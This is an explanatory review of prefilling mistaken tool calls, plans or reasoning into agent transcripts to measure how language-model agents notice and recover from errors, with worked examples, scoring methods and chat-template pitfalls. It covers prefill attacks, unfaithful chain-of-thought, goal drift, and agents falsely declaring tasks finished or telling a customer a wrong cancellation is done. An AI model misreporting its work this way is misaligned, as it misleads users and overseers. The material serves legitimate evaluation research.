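# Prefilling wrong actions or reasoning steps into language-model agent transcripts

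## What does it mean to prefill a wrong step into an agent's transcript?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a task, then repeatedly writes some reasoning, uses software to do something (such as look up a record, run a program or click a button), and reads the result, until the task ends. Over enough rounds, most agents make a mistake. People who build and study agents want to know whether an agent will notice and fix its mistake or carry on as though nothing had happened.

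Prefilling a wrong step is an experimental method in which the experimenter writes a mistake, inserts it into the record of what the agent has already thought and done, and lets the model continue from there. The model receives the inserted text as its own earlier output. Because the experimenter chose the mistake and its position, they know what went wrong and when.

### The loop and its notation

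The method depends on the fact that, by default, a language model carries nothing from one step to the next except the text that the surrounding program sends. Its weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while people use it. The text, called the transcript or history, contains the instructions, the agent's own earlier output, its requests to tools and the results. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a page of developer documentation, describes each request to generate text as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation with every request. Both companies can also store the history on their servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the old text still goes into the model, and OpenAI still bills it as input.

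Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the agent's next action as

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$$

Here $t$ counts the steps so far, $a_{t+1}$ is the agent's next action, and $g$ is the goal, the task the user has set. The history $\tau_{\le t}$ contains an initial observation $o_0$ (such as a web page that is already open) and, for every step $i$ up to and including $t$, the reasoning $r_i$, the action $a_i$ and the observation $o_i$, which is whatever the tool or environment returned. The policy $\pi$ gives each possible next action a probability. For a language-model agent, the policy is in effect the model plus its sampling settings. The dot means "over all possible actions", the vertical bar means "given", and the tilde means "drawn from", so the next action is a random draw from a distribution that the model computes from the goal and the history.

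The reasoning $r_i$, also known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, differs from the other entries because it neither changes the outside world nor returns an observation from it. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose pattern of alternating thought and action most later agents copy, treats a thought as an action that only adds to the text the model will read at the next step.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the update to an agent's history as $C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$, where $\oplus$ means "append". At each step $t$, the harness, which is the program around the model, adds the action $a_t$ word for word to the context $C_t$, followed by the result $o_t$. A failed action therefore stays in the transcript exactly as the model wrote it.

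Nothing on the right-hand side of the first formula records who wrote the history. If an experimenter replaces $\tau_{\le t}$ with an edited version $\tau'_{\le t}$, the model draws its next action from $\pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau'_{\le t})$ by exactly the same process. It has no private log to check the edit against. (It might still infer from the wording that some sentence is not its own, which is a separate empirical question.)

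### An order to cancel

In an invented example, a shop runs an agent with tools to look up an order (`get_order`), cancel it (`cancel_order`) and undo a cancellation (`restore_order`). A customer wants to cancel order 4471. The agent looks up the correct order, and then the experimenter writes a `cancel_order` call for order 4417 into the history.

| Entry | Role | Content | Symbol | Who wrote it |
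|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | Standing instructions: handle customers' orders, and check that an order has not shipped before cancelling it | $g$ | the shop |
| 2 | user | A request to cancel order 4471 | $g$ | the customer |
| 3 | assistant | Reasoning: the order must still be in the warehouse, so look it up. Tool call: `get_order(4471)` | $r_1, a_1$ | the model |
| 4 | tool | Order 4471, one desk lamp, not yet shipped | $o_1$ | the shop's database |
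| 5 | assistant | Tool call: `cancel_order(4417)` | $a_2$ | **the experimenter** |
| 6 | tool | Order 4417, status: cancelled | $o_2$ | the experimenter, or a simulated shop |

Each entry is a message with a role that labels whose message it is (system, user, assistant or tool). The assistant role marks the model's own output. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments, here an order number. A chat template joins the labelled messages into one string before the model reads them.

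The model receives entries 1 to 6 and writes entry 7, which researchers call the continuation. The model might tell the customer that the order is cancelled, in which case the desk lamp still ships and another customer loses a purchase. It might call `restore_order(4417)` and then cancel the right order. Or it might cancel 4471 but leave 4417 cancelled as well. Anyone scoring recovery has to decide how to count this partial repair.

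An experimenter who inserts a wrong tool call usually has to supply a result for it too, and that result has to fit the wrong call rather than the right one. Otherwise the transcript would contain a second error, the mismatch between call and result, and it would be hard to tell which one the model was reacting to.

### What "prefill" covers

"Prefill" has a narrow sense and a wide one. In Anthropic's documentation, a prefill is text that the developer writes in an assistant message at the end of the message list, so that the model continues from where the text stops. Anthropic's API accepts this for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for newer ones. Developers can also write earlier assistant messages themselves, including on current models, but those are not prefills in the documentation's sense.

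Researchers use "prefill" more broadly than Anthropic does. A test prompt in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prefill attack as text that the model did not generate, inserted anywhere in the transcript. Entry 5 above is a prefill in this broad sense but not in Anthropic's, because a tool result follows it. Most experiments on agents need only the broad kind, but the narrow kind matters when the experimenter wants the model to resume mid-thought.

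### Three forms of the mistake

The table shows a wrong tool call, the only one of the three forms that can change something outside the transcript. By entry 7 the shop has cancelled the wrong order, so a full repair means undoing the cancellation as well as changing course. Some inserted calls leave nothing to undo. *Agentic-DPO* (2026), a method for training agents, adds to a recorded run a needless search for a user named Alice, an error result, and a thought acknowledging the failure. The search changes nothing, so the right next action is the same as before the edit. Gumaan tests calls that fail outright, such as one with a required argument missing, and the runtime's error message appears in the history right after the call. The mistaken cancellation is worse than either because the tool reports success.

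A wrong plan step changes nothing in the environment. In the order example, the experimenter would add an assistant message after entry 4 that plans to cancel order 4417 and then confirm to the customer. The model can still depart from the prefilled plan, with nothing to undo. A plan can also have the wrong structure, for instance if it schedules the cancellation at the same time as the shipping check it depends on. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) covers structural errors like this one, among others. Its agent keeps its plan as a graph in which each node is a subtask and each arrow means "needs the result of". In every round, the agent receives the previous round's graph and the latest tool results, and must write a reflection and an updated graph. The benchmark inserts 14 types of error into correct runs and also includes faulty runs that models produced on their own. In the easier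 half, the error is in the previous round, either in the plan or in a tool result. In the harder half, errors have spread or accumulated over several rounds.

In the third form, the wrong step goes inside the reasoning trace. The experimenter lets the model's reasoning after entry 4 run for a sentence or two, adds "The lookup shows that order 4417 has not shipped, so that is the one to cancel," and cuts the text there. The model then continues from a false premise, which the tool result a few lines earlier contradicts. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this on mathematics, science and logic problems, without tools. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, cut it at one of five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and changed the last remaining step, for example by adding a faulty deduction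 or an invented mathematical fact. They then had the same model continue, so it had written everything before the altered step itself.

### How this differs from neighbouring tests

The most obvious alternative is to show a model the faulty transcript and ask what is wrong with it. This review task differs from prefilling because the question invites suspicion and the mistake is someone else's. A reader who knows that an error may be present can easily compare 4417 with 4471. In the prefilled version, the model is answering a customer, nobody asks it to look for an error, and the wrong call appears as its own finished work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a small example of how much the attribution can matter. When the answer "3" to 1 + 1 appeared in the user's message, the model objected and gave the right sum. When the same answer appeared in the model's own turn, the model simply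 ended its turn.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, point out that if a model is shown a complete chain of reasoning with a mistake in it and then asked for the final answer in a new turn, it can go back to the original question and solve it afresh. A correct answer is then weak evidence of how the model handles a mistake in the middle of its work. Instead, they cut the text straight after the altered step and make the model continue from there. The model could still re-solve the problem silently, but it no longer has a new turn to do it in.

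Another alternative is to wait for agents to fail by themselves. Those errors have the serious advantage of being real, and they are not scarce. Duan and colleagues collected 1,403 of them from 1,259 runs on web and desktop tasks and found that the agents recovered from 725, just over half. But in *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B made errors in 96% of its runs on one benchmark of multi-step tool use and repaired under a fifth of its faulty steps. The gap between those two recovery rates is hard to interpret because the models, tasks and mistakes all differ. Even on the same set of desktop tasks, the three models that Duan and colleagues compared made 588, 343 and 271 errors, so each was recovering from a different set of mistakes. Gumaan decided against using models' own failures because larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so a comparison across model sizes would mix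 up the size of the model with the difficulty of the error. With a prefilled mistake, every model gets the same 4417 at the same place, but the experimenter can't be sure that any agent would really have written it.

A third related technique is easy to confuse with prefilling because it also produces a wrong call on demand. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the experimenters intercept the agent's own call and change one argument before it runs, so that a request about London becomes one about Manchester. In the shop example, the agent asks to cancel 4471 and the system cancels 4417. Since what the agent wrote contains no mistake, its only clue is a result that doesn't match its request, so this tests how closely it reads observations.

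### History

The method was first used to test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a second model write a mistaken version of one sentence in the reasoning, dropped everything after that sentence, let the original model continue, and checked whether the final answer changed. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. With the 24% changed to 20%, the model calculated 6% and picked the option 4.67%, where its unaltered reasoning had led to the correct 7.2%. For their purposes this was a good result, because it showed that the model used its reasoning, but a study of recovery would count it as a failure. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) did measure how often models recovered, after changing a single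 number in a correct chain of thought, usually by no more than three. In agent research, Yao and colleagues had already used edits to correct a model in 2022. They edited two thoughts in a failing run of a household text game, removing a false statement and adding hints, and the agent went on to finish the task. Later work on agents prefilled mistakes instead, and in much longer passages. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) prefilled a 30-step run of simulated stock trading in which a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, had strayed from its assigned goal, then had newer models take over for ten more steps to see whether they would return to it.

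## What does a fixed faulty history isolate, and how is recovery scored?

An agent can fail often because it makes many mistakes or because it handles its mistakes badly, and its overall success rate mixes the two. Let $p$ be the share of runs in which the agent makes a mistake, $s_c$ its success rate in runs without one, and $s_f$ its success rate in runs with one. The overall success rate is then

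$$S = (1-p)\,s_c + p\,s_f$$

Two hypothetical agents both succeed in 90% of their mistake-free runs. One makes a mistake in 10% of runs and still succeeds in 30% of those, while the other makes a mistake in 30% of runs and still succeeds in 70% of those. Both have an overall success rate of 84%, so comparing overall rates would not reveal which agent recovers better from mistakes.

Prefilling a mistake puts it into every run. This sets $p$ to 1, so the measured success rate is $s_f$ for that mistake. The experiment gives no information about how often the agent would make this mistake by itself, where in a task it would do so, or why.

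### What stays fixed and what varies

Every run starts from the same task, the same earlier steps and the same mistake in the same place, under the same sampling settings. For an agent that uses tools, the environment must also match. In the shop example, the simulated database must list order 4417 as cancelled when the model takes over, or a call to `restore_order(4417)` would return something that contradicts the history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, save the history and the environment together and restore both for every continuation. They checked this on 200 saved states of a benchmark in which the agent looks up hidden values and fills them into a grid. From each state, they replayed one fixed script of actions in five restored copies and one live run, and all six ended in the same state every time.

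Running one model with and without the mistake in its history measures the mistake's effect on that model. Running several models from the same faulty history compares them on an identical mistake. But a stronger model will usually score higher from any starting point, so each model also needs a run from the correct history.

Pakhomov and colleagues say that their design does not estimate how often an agent's history disagrees with the world in ordinary use. To estimate that, they examined the unedited runs that had supplied their saved states. Agents declared 1,074 of those runs finished, and in 393 of them the grid still held a wrong value that a tool result had confirmed as set.

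### Controls

Let $q_i(\tau)$ be the probability that the model solves task $i$ when it continues from history $\tau$. With $\tau_i$ for the correct history and $\tau'_i$ for the faulty one, the damage that the mistake does on that task is

$$\Delta_i = q_i(\tau_i) - q_i(\tau'_i)$$

and a study usually reports the average over tasks. The clean control estimates $q_i(\tau_i)$. It is tempting to skip it for tasks that the model has already solved and take the value to be 1, but agents vary a lot from run to run. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on 24 tasks and planted faults in the tools rather than in the model's own text. Even with no fault, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. When a tool call timed out, 59.6% of runs ended in the same state as a clean run. That looks like serious damage next to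 100%, but it is within ordinary variation next to 63.3%. Only the complete loss of a tool clearly did harm, with 39.9%.

Because $q_i$ is a probability, a single continuation gives only a crude estimate of it. Von Recum and colleagues sampled eight continuations from every edited chain of thought and counted the correct ones, $K$. They report whether at least one was right ($K \ge 1$), whether a majority were ($K \ge 5$) and whether all were ($K = 8$). A model with a 50% chance of being right on each continuation would meet these criteria 99.6%, 36% and 0.4% of the time, respectively. Pakhomov and colleagues ran one continuation for each version of the history at each of 319 saved states, with two models. This gives a good average, but it can't show whether a model is reliably right at any one state.

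Inserting a mistake can also make the history longer, interrupt the flow of the text and bring in another writer's style. A harmless edit of about the same length shows how much of the damage comes from these side effects. In the shop example, the harmless edit could be a second, needless `get_order(4471)` call in place of `cancel_order(4417)`.

Von Recum and colleagues found that final accuracy fell more consistently when another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, keeping its meaning, than after any of the inserted mistakes. Longer reasoning was also a misleading sign of recovery from a mistake. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote reasoning 390% longer than its original after a wrong step, and 404% longer after a correct step written by another model.

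A harmless control edit is hard to match closely to the edit being tested. Pakhomov and colleagues tested whether a note that points out a mistake and gives the correct value helps an agent. Their control was a note with no task information, in the same position, with the same role and token count. Agents got 51% of the next few values correct after the control note and 66% after the informative one, so the gain did not come merely from adding a message. They also looked for earlier studies with a control matched on role, apparent author, position, number of turns and length, and found none. Their own control matches all of these except apparent author.

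### Keeping only tasks the model can solve

von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all of their models had solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. A wrong final answer then can't simply mean that the problem was too hard. Tasks that the model would fail anyway also dilute the result, because the mistake has nothing left to spoil.

But a model that solves a task half the time may get that task selected by luck, and its next failure may be bad luck rather than a failure to recover. The experimenter therefore can't use the selection run as the control and needs a fresh clean run on the selected tasks. Selected tasks also tend to be easy, and most models in that study scored close to the maximum after nearly every kind of edit. Pakhomov and colleagues instead adjusted the difficulty, aiming for each model to succeed in 25% to 75% of runs, because an effect of a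 few points can't show up near 0% or 100%.

The restriction also removes every task that the model fails from the clean history but would solve from the edited one. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, show how this can change a result. They split a run into two branches at the same point and gave the agent a fresh look at its surroundings in one of them. (This changes an observation, not the model's own text, but the arithmetic is the same.) The fresh look could rescue a failing run, harm a succeeding one, or leave the outcome unchanged. On the 93 tasks that the agent had already solved in an unmodified run, the fresh look lowered success by 6.45 points when nothing was wrong with the agent's information. This loss came from 6 harms, and as Xiao and colleagues point out, rescues were impossible by construction. On all 106 tasks there were 6 harms and 2 rescues,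 and the loss shrank to 3.77 points.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, a model attempts each of 100 tasks twice, once from the clean history and once from the faulty one. It solves 80 from the clean history, 56 from the faulty one and 52 from both.

| | Solved from the faulty history | Not solved from the faulty history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved from the clean history** | 52 | 28 | 80 |
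| **Not solved from the clean history** | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| **Total** | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The success rate is 80% from the clean history and 56% from the faulty one, a gap of 24 points and a ratio of 56/80 = 70%. Of the tasks solved from the clean history, 52/80 = 65% are also solved from the faulty one.

The last two figures differ because the model solved 4 tasks only from the faulty history. The ratio counts these tasks in its numerator although they are not among the 80 in its denominator, which raises it by 4/80, or 5 points. The model might have solved them by luck, or the mistake might have prompted a check that it would not otherwise have made. Because the ratio compares two overall rates, it is a poor measure of how often the model still solved a task after the mistake when it could solve that task without it. The 65% measures this directly but ignores the 4 tasks.

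The row and column totals don't determine the recovery rate. With totals of 80 and 56, the overlap could be anywhere from 36 to 56 tasks, so recovery could range from 45% to 70% with the same 24-point gap. Readers can't calculate the recovery rate if a study publishes only the two success rates.

If a second clean run solves only 72 of the same 80 tasks, about 8 of the 28 apparent failures to recover are due to chance, and the mistake accounts for roughly the other 20.

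Tsui reports a ratio measure called the blind spot. To calculate it, Tsui divides the success rate when the mistake is in the model's own turn by the success rate when the same mistake is in the user's message, then subtracts the result from one. The calculation doesn't use a clean history. Across 14 models without built-in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

### One run, several scores

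Final success means that the task ends in the right state. An explicit correction names the mistake and rejects it, while a silent correction reaches the right result without mentioning the mistake. Some researchers score only the next action after the faulty history, so they don't have to run the agent to the end. Gumaan, for example, measures the probability that the model repeats a failed call. The extra work of recovery is usually counted as the number of steps beyond what a clean run needs.

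These measures can give conflicting results for a single run. Here are four invented ways the shop agent could continue after its transcript shows it cancelling order 4417 instead of 4471.

| What the model does | Task ends in the right state? | Names the mistake? | Next action | Extra tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restores 4417, cancels 4471, tells the customer it is done | Yes | No | Repairs the damage | 1 |
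| Apologises for cancelling the wrong order, restores 4417, then stops | No | Yes | Repairs the damage | 0 |
| Repeats six lookups, then explains the mistake, restores 4417 and cancels 4471 | Yes | Yes | A needless lookup | 7 |
| Cancels 4471 and tells the customer it is done | No, 4417 is still cancelled | No | Same as in a clean run | 0 |

The last run would count as a full success if the scoring program looked only at the customer's own order.

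Experiments also show that noticing mistakes and recovering from them can vary separately. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had desktop-computer agents take over just after a mistake, then measured whether the agent recognised the mistake at once and whether it went on to finish the task. GPT 5.1 recognised about 34% of the mistakes and finished 23.4% of the tasks. When it worked with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds the right place on the screen, the pair also recognised about 34% but finished 55.8%. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they recovered at about the same rate.

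Measuring how often models notice an inserted error requires a control without one, because models also report problems when nothing is wrong. In Kraishan's experiment, agents reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the tool call had worked. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, 15.3% of sentences in untouched reasoning already expressed doubt.

Papers define silent correction differently. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* calls a recovery unfaithful when no text identifies the error, because the written steps then can't be the whole route to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for such silent repairs in unedited reasoning, which found them only on problems the models had probably seen in training. Duan and colleagues counted 172 of their agents' 725 recoveries as happening without recognition,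 but their definition is narrower. They treated a targeted repair as recognition even when the agent never mentioned a mistake, so they would count the first run in the table as recognised. In those 172 cases, the agent simply carried on and the problem went away, for example when it stopped switching between two product pages and picked one.

A step limit can also make a slow recovery count as a failure. Pakhomov and colleagues allowed 24 steps, and 71.4% of their continuations used all 24. Duan and colleagues saw a median recovery time of two steps on desktop tasks, but the longest recovery took 78.

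### Natural errors

The main evidence on mistakes that agents make themselves is ReInBench (October 2026), the dataset of 1,403 errors for which Duan and colleagues reported a recovery rate of just over half. Because the errors happened in ordinary runs, annotators had to decide what counted as an error and when it was over. Two language models first annotated the runs independently. Three researchers, two doctoral students and a master's student, then checked every annotation, seeing the models' labels but not one another's judgments. Where the models had disagreed, the researchers went through the whole run again together and discussed it until they agreed.

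For each error, the annotators marked where it began, where the agent recognised it (if that was visible) and where it recovered. They also recorded what the screen or tool feedback had to show for the error to count as resolved. Recovery is local, so an agent that types in the wrong box, notices and retypes has recovered even if it later fails the task. Among the 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. These differences can't be read as the effect of recovery on completion, because easy tasks probably make both more likely.

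On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. When Duan and colleagues kept only the tasks on which all three had made errors, the rates were 43.8%, 52.7% and 64.4%. Kimi's rate fell by about 8 points, so part of its apparent skill at recovery came from which tasks it had made errors on.

Natural recovery rates also vary widely between settings. On web tasks in ReInBench, a different agent built on GPT-5 had a rate of 32.8%. In *GTAGym* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in big-budget video games, agents recovered from 179 of 565 first errors, or 31.7%. The rate there was 65.7% for OpenAI's Astra and 21.6% for Kimi.

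### Which way does the bias run?

Injected errors probably make models look better at recovery than they are. Experimenters usually insert the mistake into a task the model can solve, at a point where it knows the right answer. An agent's own mistakes are more likely where it has misread the screen or lacks a fact, and the cause is often still there at the next step. Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors again, as part of a user's message, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

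Bu and colleagues also found that the hand-made mistakes in benchmarks and training data tend to be simple slips, such as an invalid click, whereas agents' own failures often come from bad planning or losing track of what they have already done. Agents had much more trouble recovering from those failures. Training on planted errors may have the same weakness. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on planted errors in Sudoku. It recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the kind it still made after ordinary training.

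Tsui treats the first of these objections as the point of the method. When a model leaves its own mistake uncorrected, a natural run can't show whether it was unable to see the mistake or saw it and didn't act. If the model corrects a mistake in a user's message but not the same mistake in its own turn, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure. Tsui acknowledges that the 64.5% blind spot is a property of the controlled design and doesn't estimate how often deployed models fail to correct themselves. Injected errors seem to me better than natural ones for finding out why recovery fails, but worse for predicting how often it will.

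Injecting errors can also bias the measured recovery rate downward. Many natural errors are small slips that the agent fixes within a step or two. A cancelled order that the tool reports as a success is a more serious mistake than most of those, so the agent could easily recover from it less often than it recovers from its own errors in ordinary use.

The inserted text may also not look like the model's own. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that models often ignored or overwrote handwritten sentences in their reasoning, while sentences resampled from the model itself had larger effects. If a model ignores a mistake because the wording is unlike its own, the experiment will overstate recovery.

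One compromise is to inject real mistakes made by agents. Bu and colleagues started from 1,500 failed runs, had experts find the step where each had gone wrong, and corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes. They then replayed the run up to the bad step, or up to five steps beyond it, and let the tested agent take over. Agents did worse the further the faulty run had gone. Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 55.1% of tasks when it took over immediately and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. Every agent faces the same realistic mistake, but for most of them it is another agent's mistake, rewritten into their own format.

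## Where in the chat format can the wrong step be placed?

An experimenter edits a list of messages. A chat template turns that list into one string, and software then splits the string into tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes. What a prefilled mistake tests depends on its position in the string and on what comes immediately after it.

### From messages to one string

Even a model trained for chat only continues a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to its Transformers software for running open models. Each model comes with a template that puts special tokens around every message to mark who sent it and where it ends. Two chat models built on Mistral-7B use quite different special tokens, and a model that receives the wrong ones performs far worse.

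Alibaba's Qwen models use a format called ChatML. It has one marker for the start of a message and one for the end, with the role in plain text after the start marker. The table shows how Qwen3's template formats the shop transcript, beginning with the agent's first lookup.

| Entry | What the template puts into the string, in order |
|---|---|
| 3 | Start marker, `assistant`, the reasoning between thinking tags, then `{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": 4471}}` between tool-call tags, end marker |
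| 4 | Start marker, `user`, the lookup result between tool-response tags, end marker |
| 5 | Start marker, `assistant`, then `{"name": "cancel_order", "arguments": {"order_id": 4417}}` between tool-call tags, end marker |
| 6 | Start marker, `user`, the cancellation result between tool-response tags, end marker |
| 7 | Start marker, `assistant`. The string stops here and the model takes over |

Qwen3's template puts tool results under the `user` role, so only the tags distinguish them from the customer's messages. Developers call the opening in the last row the generation prompt. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

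A model ends a message by producing an end marker, and the server then stops generating. An experimenter can close the turn by putting an end marker after the injected text. Without the marker, the turn stays open and the model's first token continues the injected text.

### What the model can still do after each placement

Leaving the assistant turn open mid-sentence gives the model the least freedom at first. If the prefill ends with "The order to cancel is 4417, because", the likeliest next words complete the clause, so the model usually has to give a reason for the wrong number before it can do anything else. After that it can object to the error, call the tool with the right number anyway, or continue with the wrong number. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* used this placement with roughly the first 25 words of an answer. The prefill has to stop mid-sentence because, after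 a full stop, the end-of-turn marker is a likely next token, and the model can stop without addressing the mistake, as it did when Tsui prefilled "3" as the answer to 1 + 1.

When the wrong step is in a finished assistant turn, the model continues by writing a new turn. In the chats that models train on, a new assistant turn responds to the message just before it, so if that message is a tool result with the status "cancelled", the natural next step is to tell the customer that all is well. The model has more room to correct the mistake than it would in the middle of a sentence, since it can apologise, check the order or undo the cancellation, but it has to bring the matter up itself. The message after the wrong step also affects the result. In the finished-turn version of *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, the user acknowledges the injected answer and asks for one final choice,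 which gives the model a chance to change its mind that an agent in the middle of a task would rarely get.

Placing the mistake in an open thinking block gives the model the most options. It can doubt the false premise, reread the lookup result and work out the right order number before it acts or the customer sees anything. Von Recum and colleagues inserted mistakes into chains of thought this way. If the experimenter closes the thinking block after the mistake, the model must go straight to its answer or tool call. It can still act against its own reasoning and cancel 4471, but it has no place to think about why. This placement therefore tests whether the action follows the reasoning. Some models also think between tool calls, so they get another chance to catch the mistake after the next result.

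When the wrong step is a structured tool call followed by its result, as in entries 5 and 6, the model starts a new turn and can think, call another tool or answer. The experimenter also chooses what surrounds the call. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) compared keeping failed tool calls in the history, removing them, and keeping them while adding a new user message about the failure. The choice changed the model's next action even when the wording of the added note was identical.

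Last, the wrong step can be placed in a plan in a scratchpad or memory field, which the harness copies into the prompt at every step. The model can follow the plan, depart from it or, if the harness allows, rewrite it, as agents in ParaRecover must do every round. Such a field often sits in a system or user message, so placing the wrong step there can also change the role of the text. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a copy of a model's wrong claim in a system message marked as memory. Most of their models then openly rejected the claim more often than when it appeared only in their own reasoning.

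### Faults that change the experiment

Software for running open models differs in whether it continues a final assistant message or closes it. Transformers' text-generation pipeline continues it by default. llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, has done so since ggml-org (2025) merged the change on 29 April 2025. One developer warned that this could break existing programs, because OpenAI's interface behaves differently. vLLM, a widely used server, starts a new assistant turn by default. *How to pass add_generation_prompt=False from client?*, an undated thread on vLLM's forum, explains how to turn that off by setting `add_generation_prompt` to false. The request must also set `continue_final_message` to true to remove the final message's end marker.

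If the turn closes by accident, the model receives half a sentence, an end marker and the opening of a new message. It then usually starts its answer over, which can look like a recovery. Agent frameworks can cause the same fault. Agno, a framework for building agents, has a setting that adds a user message reading "continue" whenever a conversation ends with an assistant message, and it turns this on automatically for Claude 4.6 and later (*Anthropic Append Trailing User Message*).

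With reasoning models, the prefill can also land in the wrong place. According to Hugging Face, prefilling the ordinary `content` field closes the thinking block before generation starts. To leave the block open, the experimenter has to name the reasoning field as the one to prefill (`reasoning_content` for Qwen, `thinking` for Gemma).

Templates also delete old reasoning. Qwen3's template keeps reasoning only if it comes after the customer's latest message. If the experimenter puts the false sentence about order 4417 into the reasoning of entry 3 and then adds a second customer message, the template drops that reasoning. The model never receives the mistake, and the experimenter wrongly records a perfect recovery. Tool results don't trigger the deletion, so the edit stays in the transcript while the agent is still making tool calls.

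Some hosted models also drop earlier reasoning. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, current as of November 2026, treats a whole loop of tool calls and results as one assistant turn. Opus models before 4.5, Sonnet models before 4.6 and Haiku models up to 4.5 lose their earlier reasoning when the next real user message arrives, while newer models keep it. OpenAI leaves out reasoning from earlier turns by default for models released before GPT-5.6 and includes it from GPT-5.6 on. On models that support both behaviours, developers can choose between them with the `reasoning.context` setting.

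A tool call that the experimenter types by hand may not match the model's own format. In a call to cancel order 4417, Qwen3 puts the order number under the key `arguments`, whereas Llama 3.1 uses `parameters`. If the transcript shows `cancel_order(4417)` as plain text, it mentions a cancellation but contains no tool call, and the model may copy that format in its next step, which the harness then can't run. Passing the call through the template's tool-call field avoids this, if the template has one. Gemma 3 has no tool role. When Chen and colleagues tried to give it a wrong claim as a tool result, the condition became identical to their baseline, which contains no such message, and they marked the result as not applicable.

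Reloading a saved transcript can change it even if nobody has edited it. When researchers reloaded transcripts for *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's assistant messages. The tags were visible only in the raw requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign of who had written the text.

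### Checking the rendered string

Most of these faults are easy to spot in the string itself, so an experimenter can rule them out before the first run:

1. Print the string. In Transformers, `apply_chat_template` with `tokenize=False` returns it, and llama.cpp's server returns it from `/apply-template`.
2. Search for the injected text, which should appear once, complete and under the intended role. Chen and colleagues computed a SHA-256 digest (a fingerprint that changes if any character does) of the wrong claim in every trial, and discarded and regenerated trials where it didn't match.
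3. Read the end of the string. For an open turn, the last thing should be the last word of the prefill. For a closed turn, it should be the opening of a new assistant message.
4. Compare the injected tool call with one that the model made in the same harness. Only the tool name and the arguments should differ.
5. Compare the clean and faulty strings character by character. The injected passage, with its tool result if it has one, should be the only difference.
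6. Save a run, reload it and render it again without editing anything. Any difference comes from the logging software.
7. Count the markers at the very beginning. Software that converts a printed string into tokens can add a second one unless the experimenter sets `add_special_tokens=False`.

Woo and colleagues checked 270 test items built from real coding-agent histories and confirmed that the conversations their engine produced matched those of their study code byte for byte. They also surveyed vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama in October 2026 and found that none rewrites failed tool results, so a faulty result normally reaches the template as the experimenter wrote it.

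Hosted services don't show the string, but they give some clues. Anthropic bills earlier thinking blocks as input only if the model receives them, so the token count shows whether they are still there. Each OpenAI response includes the `reasoning.context` mode the model used.

### Which hosted models accept a prefill?

Anthropic once recommended prefilling to control the format of a reply. As of November 2026, Claude models from 4.6 onwards reject prefills whether or not thinking is on. Anthropic warned developers of this for Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Older models accept a prefill only with thinking turned off, and few remain. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Sonnet 4.5 left its API on 30 November 2026 and Opus 4.5 will follow on 22 January 2027. That will leave Haiku 4.5, which has no announced retirement. Anthropic lists researchers'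 loss of access for comparative studies among the downsides of retiring models.

Claude's reasoning is even harder to edit. The API returns a summary of the reasoning or an empty field, along with a signature that contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. When the harness sends the reasoning block back, Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and gives the model the original reasoning, ignoring any text a developer has typed into the empty field. Experimenters can't repeat von Recum and colleagues' procedure on these models because they can't read or change the raw reasoning.

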